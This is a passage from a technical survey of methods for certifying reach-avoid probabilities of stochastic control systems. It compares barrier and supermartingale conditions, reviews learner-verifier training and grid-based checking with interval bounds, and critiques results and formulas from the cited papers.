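Cao and colleagues call the existence of one common κ for infinite initial sets an open question, but a common κ does not always exist. One counterexample is a countdown that may start at any positive whole number n and falls by one per step. Every run reaches 0, but the condition forces h(n) ≤ κⁿ, which is below any fixed p for large n. Guaranteeing a common κ therefore requires some restriction on the initial set or the dynamics.

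Completeness also matters less in practice if the theorem supplies a discontinuous function. The exact probability typically jumps at the edge of the target, whereas a neural network with the usual activation functions is continuous. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) addresses this gap for unlimited horizons, and *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) is its continuous-time counterpart.

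The last condition in the comparison avoids both the discount and the assumption by adding a second function. Here h₁ satisfies the conditions on v, and a bounded function h₂ satisfies

h₁(x) ≤ E[h₂(x′)] − h₂(x) at every undecided state.

Summing this inequality along a run shows that the expected values of h₁ over all undecided steps add up to at most the range of h₂. Their average over the first n steps is therefore at most zero in the limit as n grows, so undecided runs cannot raise the bound. Like the discounted condition, this one is complete for a single starting state and a threshold strictly below the true reach-avoid probability.

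Reversing all the inequalities gives an upper bound on the reach-avoid probability, with which one can show that a policy misses its threshold.

### Which searches are convex

A condition is convex if the average of two certificates is again a certificate. Every local optimum of the search for a certificate is then global, and for polynomial systems, semidefinite programming can carry out the search, as in the sum-of-squares method.

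The RASM conditions are not convex, because the region where V has to decrease depends on V. Suppose λ is 10 and two RASMs take the values 2 and 16 at some state. The second is above λ, so it does not have to decrease there and may rise steeply. Their average is 9, so it has to decrease there, but it may rise because the second RASM does.

| Condition | Highest threshold it can prove | Needs a set the system never leaves | Convex |
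|---|---|---|---|
| Pair h₁, h₂ | The probability of staying safe forever | No | Yes |
| Additive or multiplicative RASM | Always below 1; no general converse in the comparison | Yes, or an extension of V | No |
| Undiscounted v | The true probability, if every run is decided | No | Yes |
| Discounted h | Anything below the true probability, for one start | No | Once κ is fixed |
| h₁ with a bounded h₂ | Anything below the true probability, for one start | No | Yes |

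For the conditions with "No" in the third column, one can stop the system when it leaves the safe set. The functions then only need to be defined on the safe set and on the states reachable from it in one step.

RASMs remain useful despite the results in the table. If V is a RASM, then h = 1 − (1−p)·V satisfies a variant of the discounted condition that requires the inequality only where h ≥ 0, with any κ in [1/(1 + (1−p)·ε), 1). The variant therefore proves everything that a RASM proves, but it is no longer convex and again needs a set that the system never leaves. Convexity in the function values is little help when training a neural network anyway, since the values depend nonlinearly on the weights.

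### Polynomials and small networks on four test systems

Cao and colleagues tested each applicable condition using both semidefinite programming with polynomial functions and counterexample-guided synthesis. In the second method, a program trains a small neural network, looks for states that violate the condition, adds them to the training data and repeats, here for at most ten rounds.

In their first system the safe set is the unit disc, the start is near (−0.2, −0.8), and the target is a small disc around (0, 0.5). Semidefinite programming found discounted certificates for thresholds of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.65 with polynomials of degree 8, 10 and 16, in about 2.5, 5 and 18 seconds. The condition with h₁ and a bounded h₂ also solved the problem. The paired condition failed every time, and more computing would not have rescued it. The second coordinate follows

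y′ = y + 0.01·(−0.5·y + 1 + θ),

where θ is noise with mean zero, so y drifts towards 2 and the system is certain to leave the disc. The probability of staying safe forever is 0, as in the case with Gaussian noise.

The second system is a predator-prey model whose target contains a resting point. All the conditions they tried, including the pair, certified thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9 in 2.5 to 6 seconds. But the pair failed for the easier threshold of 0.6, where the polynomials had degree 8 instead of 10 or 12. The discount factor κ reported for this model, 9×10⁻⁴, must be a misprint, because no run starts in the target and the discounted condition therefore can't prove a probability above κ. A κ of 0.0009 could not certify even the 0.6 threshold.

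Training networks failed on both systems. It did better on the third, the linear system from the end of the last section, where the true probability is 1. The times are in seconds, and the networks have two hidden layers of four or eight units:

| Condition | 4 units, p = 0.6 | 4 units, p = 0.8 | 8 units, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair h₁, h₂ | failed (367) | failed (361) | failed (662) |
| Undiscounted v | 12 | failed (110) | 33 |
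| Additive RASM | 15 | failed (153) | 31 |
| Multiplicative RASM | 7 | failed (61) | 14 |
| Discounted h | 21 | 22 | 33 |
| Discounted where h ≥ 0 | 17 | 14 | 29 |
| h₁ with a bounded h₂ | 34 | 33 | 65 |

The last condition had an advantage in the four-unit columns because its h₂ had eight units. The pair's failures here come from the search, not the condition. Semidefinite programming found a pair of degree-4 polynomials for p = 0.8 in 0.72 seconds, whereas training ran for eleven minutes without finding one.

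The fourth system contains a sine, so semidefinite programming does not apply. Trained networks certified thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 in 47 to 183 seconds with the discounted condition and with h₁ and a bounded h₂. The pair failed again. These thresholds are modest, because a run from the centre of the initial set reaches the target after six steps without noise, and the noise changes the speed by at most 0.01 per step.

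The researchers conclude from these runs that the discounted condition and the one with a bounded h₂ solve every problem, and that semidefinite programming beats training where it applies. The first conclusion agrees with the theory. The differences in running time are weaker evidence, since each entry comes from a single heuristic search on a two-dimensional system. The researchers warn that the results depend heavily on the choice of network and on which counterexamples turn up.

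### Certificates that vary with time

The functions so far assign each state a single value that doesn't depend on time. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Rayan Mazouz, Luca Laurenti and Morteza Lahijanian, March 2026) uses a separate function R(x, i) for each number i of remaining steps. Ideally, R(x, i) would be the probability of succeeding within i steps. That probability is 1 on the target and 0 on the unsafe set. At undecided states, it is 0 when i = 0 and otherwise the average of R(x′, i−1) over the next state x′.

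Polynomials cannot match these values exactly. A polynomial that is zero on a whole region is zero everywhere, so no useful one vanishes on the unsafe set. The method therefore allows errors αᵢ and βᵢ, none of them negative:

- R(x, i) ≥ 0 at every state, R(x, i) ≤ 1 + αᵢ on X_T, and R(x, i) ≤ αᵢ on X_U;
- R(x, 0) ≤ α₀ at undecided states;
- R(x, i) ≤ E[R(x′, i−1)] − αᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ + βᵢ at undecided states, for i from 1 to H.

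By induction over i, R(x, i) − αᵢ − (β₁ + … + βᵢ) is at most the probability of succeeding within i steps. For a horizon of H steps, the certified probability is the smallest value of R(x, H) on X₀, minus α_H and β₁ + … + β_H. The program is convex and optimises the functions and errors together to maximise this probability.

On a problem with a 50-step horizon, this method certified 0.62 with polynomials of degree 4 and 0.78 with degree 6. The earlier conditions in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024), also by Xue, gave 0.28 and 0.35 at these degrees, and only 0.61 at degree 18.

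The gain grows with the number of dimensions. For a linearised aircraft model with three state variables, a single function for an unlimited horizon gave a bound of 0.00 at degrees 10 and 20 and needed degree 24 to reach 0.90, which took 417 seconds. Time-varying functions of degree 6 reached 0.98 in 69 seconds. A polynomial in three variables has 2,925 coefficients at degree 24 and 84 at degree 6, so the twelve functions in this certificate have 1,008 in total. At equal degree, the time-varying search takes up to (H+1)³ times as much computation.

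Twelve functions suffice for an unlimited horizon because the method proves arrival within 11 steps, which implies eventual arrival. The 0.98 bound therefore also holds for a horizon of 20 steps. The direct search for that horizon, with functions of the same degree, certified only 0.82, so the shortfall comes from the search rather than the aircraft.

Mazouz and colleagues also report results for a single function on finite horizons, but these are not a safe baseline because their theorem for that case omits the requirement on R(x, 0) that the induction needs as its base case. The theorem would therefore certify success within any number of steps even for a system that never moves. On unlimited horizons, the single function is sound for the aircraft model. The noise there is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded, so every run is decided with probability 1, and R minus its error α is a valid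 v.

The experiments cover linear and polynomial systems of up to three dimensions with linear controllers. The closed-loop dynamics must be polynomial, so the method does not directly apply to neural network policies. Mazouz and colleagues suggest enclosing other dynamics between simpler convex bounds, which would add error to the certified probability.

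## Learning the certificate and the policy together

Searches over polynomials need polynomial dynamics, and the dynamics are rarely polynomial under a neural network policy. Žikelić and colleagues therefore make the certificate V a neural network too and train it together with the policy. A learner adjusts both networks until V comes close to meeting the RASM conditions, and a verifier then checks whether V meets them at every state. If it doesn't, the verifier returns states where the check failed, and the learner adds them to its data and trains again. Chatterjee and colleagues class this loop as counterexample-guided synthesis, the method from the last section, but with the policy trained as well.

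### Preparing the two networks

Training two networks at once is unstable, because each one's training objective shifts whenever the other changes. Žikelić and colleagues therefore train the policy alone first, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. The reward is 1 for every step in the target, −1 for every step in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. Their main experiment uses 100 rounds of PPO, each with data from 30 simulated episodes. They add random noise to the actions to make the policy explore, and reduce the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 50 rounds.

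A policy can earn a high reward of this kind and still be unsafe. With their discount factor of 0.99, a run that reaches the target at step 20 and stays there collects about 82, and one that reaches it at step 15 collects about 86. Unless the episode ends at a violation, a shortcut that saves these five steps but spends two steps in the unsafe set loses less than 2 for those two steps and still earns a higher total reward.

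The certificate network has two hidden layers of 128 units and a single output, which passes through the softplus function log(1 + eᶻ). Softplus is always positive, so V always meets the non-negativity condition and neither program has to handle that condition.

The algorithm then lays a grid over the state space and builds one training set for each remaining condition. The first contains the grid points in the initial set, the second those in the unsafe set, and the third those outside the target.

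### The loss terms

The learner minimises a sum of penalties by gradient descent. With λ = 1/(1−p) as before, the terms for the three conditions are:

- Initial condition: the largest amount by which V exceeds 1 at any training state in X₀, or 0 if it never does.
- Safety condition: the largest amount by which V falls short of λ at any training state in X_U, or 0 if it never does.
- Expected decrease condition: the average, over the training states x outside the target, of

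max( (1/N)·Σ V(f(x, π(x), ωᵢ)) − V(x) + τ·K, 0 ).

Here ω₁ to ω_N are random draws of the noise, and the sum runs over them. The sample mean stands in for the expected value, which has no known formula. The term τ·K is a safety margin. The verifier demands a fall of more than τ·K at each grid point so that V also falls at the states in between, and the learner aims for the same margin. In it, τ is the mesh and

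K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1),

where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy.

Of these penalties, only the expected-decrease penalty involves the policy. Gradient descent can reduce this penalty by raising V at x or by lowering V at the likely next states. It can also change the policy's action so that the system moves to states where V is already low. Changing the action this way requires the derivatives of f, which are available because f is known.

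A further penalty keeps the Lipschitz constants of both networks small. For each layer, the learner sums the absolute values in each column of the weight matrix and takes the largest sum. The product of these largest sums over all layers is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and the learner penalizes any excess of this bound over a chosen limit. The policy is already trained with this penalty during PPO.

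A larger K requires a finer grid. If L_f is 1, L_π is 4 and L_V is 20, then K is 120, and on a grid with mesh τ = 0.001 the certificate has to fall by more than 0.12 per step. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore cap L_V at the value where τ·K equals a margin chosen in advance.

Žikelić and colleagues also add a loss term that encourages V to have its minimum inside the target. No RASM condition requires this, but they observed that it sometimes kept the policy from drifting away from the target.

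When the verifier finds a violation, it adds the violating states to the matching training set. The next round also uses a finer grid, which shrinks the margin. The loop stops when every check passes, and the algorithm returns the guarantee for the threshold p. If time runs out first, it returns "Unknown".

### Why a small loss proves nothing

A loss of zero covers only the training states and the sampled noise values, not the states between the grid points. Because the loss for the decrease condition is an average, even a violation at a training state may barely raise it. If one state among 10,000 misses the margin by 0.5 and the others meet it, the loss is 0.00005.

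A safety proof has to account for rare, large jumps in V, but sampling can miss them. Suppose V is 5 at some state. With probability 0.99 the next value is 4, and with probability 0.01 a strong gust sends the system to a state where V is 200. The expected next value is 0.99·4 + 0.01·200 = 5.96, so V rises on average and the decrease condition fails. But 16 random draws all miss the gust with probability 0.85, and the sample mean is then 4, a decrease of 1.

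A valid certificate can have a positive loss. Žikelić and colleagues prove that once V has passed the verifier and the Lipschitz constants are below their limits, the loss tends to zero as the number of noise samples grows. They assume that the verifier has checked the decrease at every training state. But the training set starts with all grid points outside the target, including those where V is far above λ, and the verifier skips those points because a RASM may rise there. If V rises there on average, the loss stays positive however many samples the learner draws.

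Like any mistake in the learner, this error can waste time but can't make the guarantee false, because the guarantee depends only on the verifier being correct. The verifier bounds the expected value from above by splitting the range of the noise into cells, and it covers the gaps between grid points with the margin τ·K.

The method is not guaranteed to succeed. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that gradient descent may not find the lowest possible loss, because the loss is not convex in the network's weights. One round can even produce a worse candidate than the previous round, despite the added counterexamples.

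### The 2023 experiments

Žikelić and colleagues presented their results at a conference in 2023, with three tasks in two dimensions and a limit of three hours per run. The pendulum is the one described at the start. In the collision task, the agent starts near the left or right edge of a square and has to reach the centre between two obstacles. Its commands lose force near an obstacle, which also draws it in. The third task is a linear system

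x′ = x + 0.045·y + 0.45·g(u) + 0.01·ω₁,
y′ = 0.9·y + 0.5·g(u) + 0.005·ω₂,

with g as for the pendulum and noise values ω₁ and ω₂ between −1 and 1.

They ran the loop with several thresholds and reported the highest probability they could prove for each task. The table lists these figures, including those for the baseline (the rescaled ranking supermartingale) and for the weaker policies with only 20 rounds of PPO.

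| Task | Baseline, 100 PPO rounds | RASM, 100 PPO rounds | 20 PPO rounds, policy then fixed | 20 PPO rounds, policy trained with V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | Failed after 10 rounds of the loop | 96.7% after 4 rounds |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | Failed after 7 rounds | Failed after 7 rounds |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% | Failed after 9 rounds | 80.9% after 3 rounds |

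At the time, no other method gave reach-avoid guarantees for such systems over an unlimited horizon, so the researchers had no closer baseline. The probabilities are now well below the state of the art, as Badings and colleagues have verified thresholds as high as 99.9999%.

The linear system is easier than its 93.3% suggests. Runs start with x between 0.2 and 0.25 in absolute value and y at most 0.1, right next to the target [−0.2, 0.2]², while the unsafe states have x beyond 1.4. Take any policy that pushes with a force of 0.15 towards x = 0 from these starting points. After one step, |x| is at most

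0.25 + 0.045·0.1 − 0.45·0.15 + 0.01 = 0.197,

and |y| is at most 0.09 + 0.075 + 0.005 = 0.17. Whatever the noise, the system has arrived, so this policy has a reach-avoid probability of exactly 1. The missing 6.7 percentage points therefore reflect the limits of the search or a poor learned policy, and not any difficulty in the task.

Small differences between the entries also mean little. On the linear system, joint training after 20 rounds of PPO gave a higher bound than joint training after 100 rounds. The paper reports a single figure per task, with no spread over repeated runs.

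The appendix also describes a step that raises the bound after training. It subtracts the smallest value of V from V, then divides the result by its largest value on the initial set. The subtraction, which also tightened the bound on the eleven-state walk, helps here because softplus keeps V above zero. The uneven percentages in the table suggest they include this step.

However, the published formula for the new bound can be unsound, because it uses the smallest value of the rescaled V on the unsafe set, which may lie above the level up to which the verifier checked the expected decrease. Suppose the smallest value of V is 0, V is at most 1 on the initial set, λ is 10, and the smallest value on the unsafe set is 20. The formula then gives 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. But where V is between 10 and 20, the policy may do anything, including move straight into the unsafe set, so the proof supports only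 0.90. The formula is always sound if it uses the rescaled λ instead. Otherwise, the decrease has to be checked again up to the higher level. The baseline doesn't have this problem, since a ranking supermartingale decreases in expectation everywhere outside the target.

### Checking a given policy or changing it

Žikelić and colleagues conclude from the results with 20 rounds of PPO that their algorithm can repair an unsafe policy, though it needs a decent one to start from, as the pendulum results show. The results support the claim that joint training succeeds where training V alone does not. The reason is less clear, because the timeouts don't show whether the fixed policies were unsafe or only hard to certify. The paper also doesn't report what happened when the researchers kept a policy fixed after 100 rounds of PPO.

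Changing the policy can make the system succeed more often, and it can also make the same success rate easier to prove. For example, if L_f is 1 and training lowers L_π from 40 to 4, then K falls by a factor of 7 for the same certificate, even if the smoother policy is no safer than the original. The verifier can then use a mesh seven times as coarse, which in two dimensions reduces the number of grid points by a factor of 49.

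The resulting guarantee covers only the changed policy, which is enough for an engineer who is still designing the controller. If the controller has already passed its road tests, or if someone else supplied it, the guarantee does not cover the version in use. The loss also contains no term for speed, energy use or closeness to the original policy, so the repair may worsen any of these.

Later work has kept this ambiguity. Badings and colleagues state their problem as deciding whether a given neural network policy meets the specification, but their learner can update the policy in response to counterexamples, and any proof then applies to the updated policy. *Training with Hard Constraints* treats the two tasks separately in continuous time, with the controller given in one and learned together with the certificate in the other. Cao and colleagues used polynomials and small networks to certify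 fixed systems that contain no neural network policy.

Verifying a fixed policy is harder still when f is unknown and one can only draw samples from the system. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study this problem for systems with finitely many states, where the goal is to prove that the system reaches the target with probability 1. In their three-state example, the start leads to a middle state, which moves to the target with a tiny probability ε and otherwise stays put. The system reaches the target with probability 1 for every ε > 0, but never reaches it if ε is 0. Seeing the move even once with probability 95% takes about 3/ε samples, or three million if ε is one in a million. Since ε is unknown, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to tell a valid certificate from an invalid one.

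This example doesn't support Akshay and colleagues' further conclusion that nobody can learn a valid certificate from a bounded number of samples. The function with the values 2, 1 and 0 at the three states falls on average for every ε > 0, so one can write it down without any samples. A small change to the example repairs the argument. Suppose there are two states outside the target, and the system almost always stays where it is. From one state it occasionally moves to the target, and from the other it occasionally moves to the first, but the learner doesn't know which is which. A certificate has to be larger at the state further from the target, and until a rare move occurs the learner can only guess which state that is.

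Knowing a lower bound on all the non-zero transition probabilities removes the obstacle. Akshay and colleagues then estimate the transition probabilities from samples and compute the mean number of steps to the target from each state of the estimated model. In that model, this function falls by exactly 1 per step on average. They prove that it is also a valid certificate for the true system if the estimate is accurate enough. Because the estimate comes from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than with certainty. In their experiments, the certificate often remained valid even when the estimate was less accurate than the proof requires.

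### Value functions as certificates

The mean number of steps to the target depends on the policy, but finding it doesn't require changing the policy. Reinforcement learning routinely estimates quantities of this kind. The value function J(x) of a policy is the expected sum of future rewards from state x, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by κᵗ for a discount factor κ below 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that under a suitable reward, a policy's value function gives a certificate.

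Take the case of reaching a target with probability 1, and let the reward be 1 at every step in the target and 0 elsewhere. J can then be at most 1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1−κ), so the function

W(x) = 1/(1−κ) − J(x)

is non-negative. Outside the target there is no immediate reward, which means that J(x) = κ·E[J(x′)], where x′ is again the next state. Rearranging gives

E[J(x′)] − J(x) = ((1−κ)/κ)·J(x).

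So J rises on average wherever the system has some chance of arriving, and W falls by the same amount. A ranking supermartingale must fall by at least a fixed ε on average, and W does so if the number of steps to arrival, now written τ, has a mean of at most H from every state. Then J(x) is at least E[κ^τ], because arrival brings a reward of at least 1. Since κ^τ is convex in τ, its average is at least its value at the mean of τ (Jensen's inequality), which is at least κ^H. Hence W falls on average by at least ε = (1−κ)·κ^(H−1).

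The theorem assumes the following:

- There is a set of states that contains the starting state and that the system never leaves.
- From every state in this set, the system reaches the target with probability 1.
- One number H bounds the mean number of steps to the target from all states in the set.

The state space may be finite or continuous. The assumptions include the property to be proved, so the theorem cannot replace the check. The theorem is useful because it turns the search for a certificate into the familiar task of evaluating a policy. Once W passes the check, the guarantee holds, even if nobody has confirmed the last two assumptions independently. One still needs the set that the system never leaves, and finding it is a separate problem.

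The eleven-state walk gives an example of such a certificate. Suppose the walker steps back from 10 to 9, as in the variant considered earlier, so that it reaches 0 with probability 1 and then stays there. With κ = 0.99, W is 4.78 at state 2 and 19.8 at state 10, and it falls by at least 0.81 on average from every state outside the target. When the system never leaves the target after reaching it, W(x) is the expected value of 1 + κ + … + κ^(τ−1), a discounted count of the steps left to reach the target. As κ approaches 1, W(x) approaches the mean number of steps, which is the certificate of Akshay and colleagues.

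W gives a poor safety bound. The ratio W(2)/W(10) implies only that the walker reaches 0 before visiting 10 with probability at least 0.76, while the true probability is 0.9991. The function x/2 had the same weakness because both functions roughly measure the time the walker takes to reach 0.

Abate and colleagues tested the theory on a maze of 20 by 20 cells with walls and holes. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. They wrote eight tasks in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. The simplest was to reach a region b, and a harder one was to reach b without entering a hole. They paired the maze with a small automaton that tracks progress on the task, and adapted the reward. One of their two reward designs requires knowing which states the policy can never leave. The other requires only the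 task, but it discounts only the steps that carry a reward.

For each task they took one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that doesn't. They computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations and checked the certificate's conditions at every reachable state. The conditions held for all eight successful policies and failed for the eight others. PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities on finite models, confirmed the classification. For example, the policy that failed the check for reaching b succeeds with probability 0.176.

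These results were guaranteed if the theory and the code are right. A valid certificate for a failing policy would prove something false, and in a finite system a policy that always reaches its target has a bounded mean arrival time. The tests therefore provide no evidence about value functions learned by a neural network, which Abate and colleagues leave for future work.

Suppose that the system stays in the target after arriving, with κ = 0.99 and H = 100. The value function J is then 100 in the target, and W is guaranteed to fall by 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. An error in a learned J affects both the value at x and the average over the next states, so errors of up to 0.18 on J's scale of 0 to 100 are harmless. In a continuous state space, the verifier's margin τ·K would use up part of this allowance.

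The theorem also covers only properties that hold with probability 1, so it doesn't apply to a noisy pendulum that sometimes falls. For reach-avoid probabilities below 1, *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a modified Bellman equation, a recursion like the one for J, whose solution is a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability of a fixed policy. The equation suits settings where the learner can only sample the system. A solution learned from samples satisfies the equation only approximately, and confirming the bound involves the same difficulty with rare events that Akshay and colleagues describe.

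## Checking a certificate with grids and interval bounds

Softplus ensures that V is non-negative, which is one of the four RASM conditions, and the verifier has to check the other three at every state. The initial and safety conditions concern only the value of V on a region, so the verifier can cover the region with small boxes and bound V on each. The expected decrease condition is much harder to check, because it compares V at a state with the average of V over all possible next states, and the next state depends on the neural network policy.

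### Bounding a network on a box

Interval bound propagation takes a box of inputs and computes, layer by layer, an interval guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, its outputs for a box with centre c and half-widths r lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU and softplus never decrease as their input grows, so applying them to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval. The procedure takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

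The resulting bounds are valid but often loose. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5), and output a − 2b. Its true output range is [0, 0.5]. Interval bound propagation puts a in [0, 1] and b in [0, 0.5], which gives an output range of [−1, 1], four times as wide as the true one. The method does not account for a and b depending on the same x, so it allows impossible combinations such as a = 0 and b = 0.5. Smaller boxes reduce the error. With ten boxes of width 0.1, the bounds together cover [−0.1, 0.6].

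Žikelić and colleagues check the initial and safety conditions by dividing the state space into cells and bounding V on each one. The upper bound must be at most 1 on every cell that overlaps X₀, and the lower bound must be at least λ on every cell that overlaps X_U. These conditions apply to the whole cell even if only part of it lies in the set, so the check is slightly stricter than the definition.

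### Why the decrease condition is harder

In a deterministic system each state has one successor, so the decrease condition contains no average. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that earlier methods could therefore check it with an off-the-shelf solver. With noise, the condition contains an average that has no known closed form, so the verifier instead has to handle a continuum of states and, at each one, usually a continuum of noise values.

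The grid check evaluates the condition at single states and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps between them. An alternative is to use intervals to propagate a whole cell of states through the policy, the dynamics and V, and to compare the result with V on the same cell. Badings and colleagues did not try this, and note that it would require piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics. Using intervals would also lose the dependence between V(x) and V at the next state, which are both functions of x.

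### Where the margin comes from

Let τ be the mesh, so that every state x has a grid point g with ‖x − g‖ ≤ τ. Suppose the verifier has computed the expected next value of V from g. The expected next value from x can differ from it only by a limited amount:

1. The actions π(x) and π(g) differ by at most L_π·τ, so state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)·τ.
2. For the same noise value ω, the two next states differ by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ.
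3. The values of V at these next states differ by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. This holds for every ω, so it also holds for the averages.

Meanwhile V(x) may be lower than V(g), but by at most L_V·τ. In the worst case both differences reduce the decrease at x, and together they come to τ·K, the margin already used in the learner's loss, with

K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

If the verifier can show at a grid point that

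E[V(f(g, π(g), ω))] < V(g) − τ·K,

then V falls on average at every state within τ of g. The definition also requires a single ε for all states. The grid supplies it, because there are finitely many grid points, and ε can be the smallest amount by which any of them beats its margin.

The verifier needs L_f to compute K. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the user provides it, and the proof is invalid if the value is too small. L_f only has to bound the effect of changing the state and the action, since the argument compares the two next states under the same noise.

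Some grid points need checking even though the RASM conditions do not apply to them, because a state just outside the target may have its nearest grid point inside it. The theorem of Žikelić and colleagues therefore requires the inequality at every corner of every cell that contains a non-target state and on which V may be below λ. Their printed pseudocode is less strict and reports a violation only if the grid point itself lies outside the target and has V below λ. Because it can return a guarantee even when the inequality fails at other corners, a correct implementation has to follow the theorem instead.

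### A looser margin

The derivation above uses L_V twice, once for the next states and once for V(x) itself. Badings and colleagues replace the second use with interval bound propagation. They centre a cell on each grid point g and compute a lower bound V_LB(g) on V over the whole cell. The requirement is then

E[V(f(g, π(g), ω))] < V_LB(g) − τ·K₀, with K₀ = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1).

Since K = K₀ + L_V, this version is easier to satisfy whenever V_LB(g) is above V(g) − τ·L_V. Both are valid lower bounds on V over the cell, so a verifier could always use the higher one. Badings and colleagues find that interval bounds are usually slightly better than Lipschitz bounds here.

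Badings and colleagues gain more by splitting L_f into L_x, the effect of changing the state alone, and L_u, the effect of changing the action alone. The factor L_f·(L_π + 1) then becomes L_x + L_u·L_π. For the collision task they give L_x = 3 and L_u = 0.2, so a single constant L_f has to be 3. With a policy whose L_π is 4, the factor falls from 15 to 3.8, which allows a mesh almost four times as coarse. The gain is much smaller for the pendulum, where L_x is 1.79 and L_u is 8.4. With the same L_π, the factor falls from 42 to about 35.4. Badings and colleagues also tighten the bounds on L_V and L_π by weighting the neurons of each layer.

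### Bounding the average over the noise

At a grid point the state is fixed, so the action is a known number and only the noise varies. The verifier cuts the range of the noise into cells N₁, …, N_k. Within a cell, V at the next state is never above its maximum there, so

E[V(f(g, π(g), ω))] ≤ Σ P(ω in Nᵢ) · (upper bound on V over the next states from Nᵢ).

To get each upper bound, the verifier computes the box of next states that the noise cell can produce and bounds V over that box with interval bound propagation. This replaces the average with a finite sum that is never below the true value, and smaller noise cells bring the sum closer to it.

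The main text of the paper by Žikelić and colleagues weights each cell by its probability, which is correct for any noise density. The formula in its appendix instead weights every cell by the largest volume of any cell, which is valid only if the density never exceeds 1. For example, noise spread uniformly over [0, 0.1] has density 10, and the volumes of equal cells add up to 0.1. If V were 5 everywhere, the appendix formula would give an upper bound of 0.5, although the expected value of V would be 5.

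If the noise is bounded, finitely many bounded cells cover its range. For unbounded noise with independent components, such as Gaussian noise, Žikelić and colleagues use the probability integral transform, which expresses each component as a function of a variable uniform on [0, 1]. They then divide [0, 1] into cells, and cells of equal length have equal probability. Badings and colleagues allow only bounded noise, and in all their experiments each component has a triangular distribution on [−1, 1] with density 1 − |ω|.

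### One grid point, with invented numbers

Suppose V(g) = 5 at some grid point, λ is 10 and the mesh is 0.001. As in the earlier example, let L_V = 20, L_f = 1 and L_π = 4, so that K = 120 and K₀ = 100. There is one noise component with the triangular distribution, and V at the next state is 4.735 + 0.6·ω. The true average is therefore 4.735, a fall of 0.265. With four noise cells, and assuming that interval bound propagation gives the exact maximum on each, the verifier computes:

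| Noise cell | Probability | Upper bound on V | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.125 | 4.435 | 0.554 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.375 | 4.735 | 1.776 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 5.035 | 1.888 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.125 | 5.335 | 0.667 |
| Sum | 1 | | 4.885 |

The check with K requires a value below 5 − 0.12 = 4.88, so it fails by 0.005. If the lower bound on V over the cell around g is 4.99, the check with K₀ requires a value below 4.99 − 0.10 = 4.89 and passes by 0.005.

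Most of the overestimate comes from using only four noise cells, which raises the average by 0.15. Eight cells would raise it by only 0.075, to 4.81, and both checks would pass comfortably. The verifier can therefore use its computing time for more grid points or more noise cells, and either can make a failed check pass.

### How the cost grows with the dimension

If distance is the sum of absolute coordinate differences, every point in a d-dimensional cube with half-width τ/d is within τ of the cube's centre. Covering the box [−1, 1]^d with such cubes takes d/τ cells per axis, or (d/τ)^d in total. The table uses a mesh of τ = 0.01. Its last column gives the number of times the verifier must propagate a box through V, assuming d noise components, each divided into ten cells.

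| Dimension | Cells per axis | Cells in total | Boxes pushed through V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 3 | 300 | 27 million | 27 billion |
| 4 | 400 | 25.6 billion | 256 trillion |

The check in four dimensions would take about three days at a billion boxes per second. The learner-verifier loop runs a new check in every round, and Badings and colleagues report 3 to 10 verifier rounds for a typical benchmark.

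A mesh of 0.01 is often too coarse. V is never negative, so the left side of the check is at least 0, and V_LB(g) must be above τ·K₀ at every point that passes. V_LB is at most 1 on a cell that contains a starting state outside the target, so a certificate can pass only if τ·K₀ is below 1.

For the pendulum with p = 0.9, V has to rise from 1 to 10 between the initial set and the unsafe set, which are 0.3 apart, so L_V is at least 30. With a very smooth policy (L_π = 1), K₀ is at least 30·(1.79 + 8.4), or about 306, and the mesh has to be below 0.0033. A uniform grid over the box [−0.7, 0.7]² then needs at least 183,000 cells. A higher p requires a steeper V and a finer grid.

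The measured times grow more slowly than the table suggests. For a threshold of 0.9, the method of Badings and colleagues took between 50 and 109 seconds on average on their four two-dimensional tasks, and 319 and 453 seconds on two three-dimensional tasks, all on one machine with a fast graphics card. In four dimensions they give only a preliminary result, for a simulated drone. The loop verified thresholds up to 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but in only 5 of 10 runs. These times include training the certificate, and the settings differ between the tasks, so they do not measure the growth in verification time alone. Badings and colleagues also use certificates with smaller Lipschitz constants than a RASM needs, and they refine the grid only where a check fails.

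### Refining the grid only where it fails

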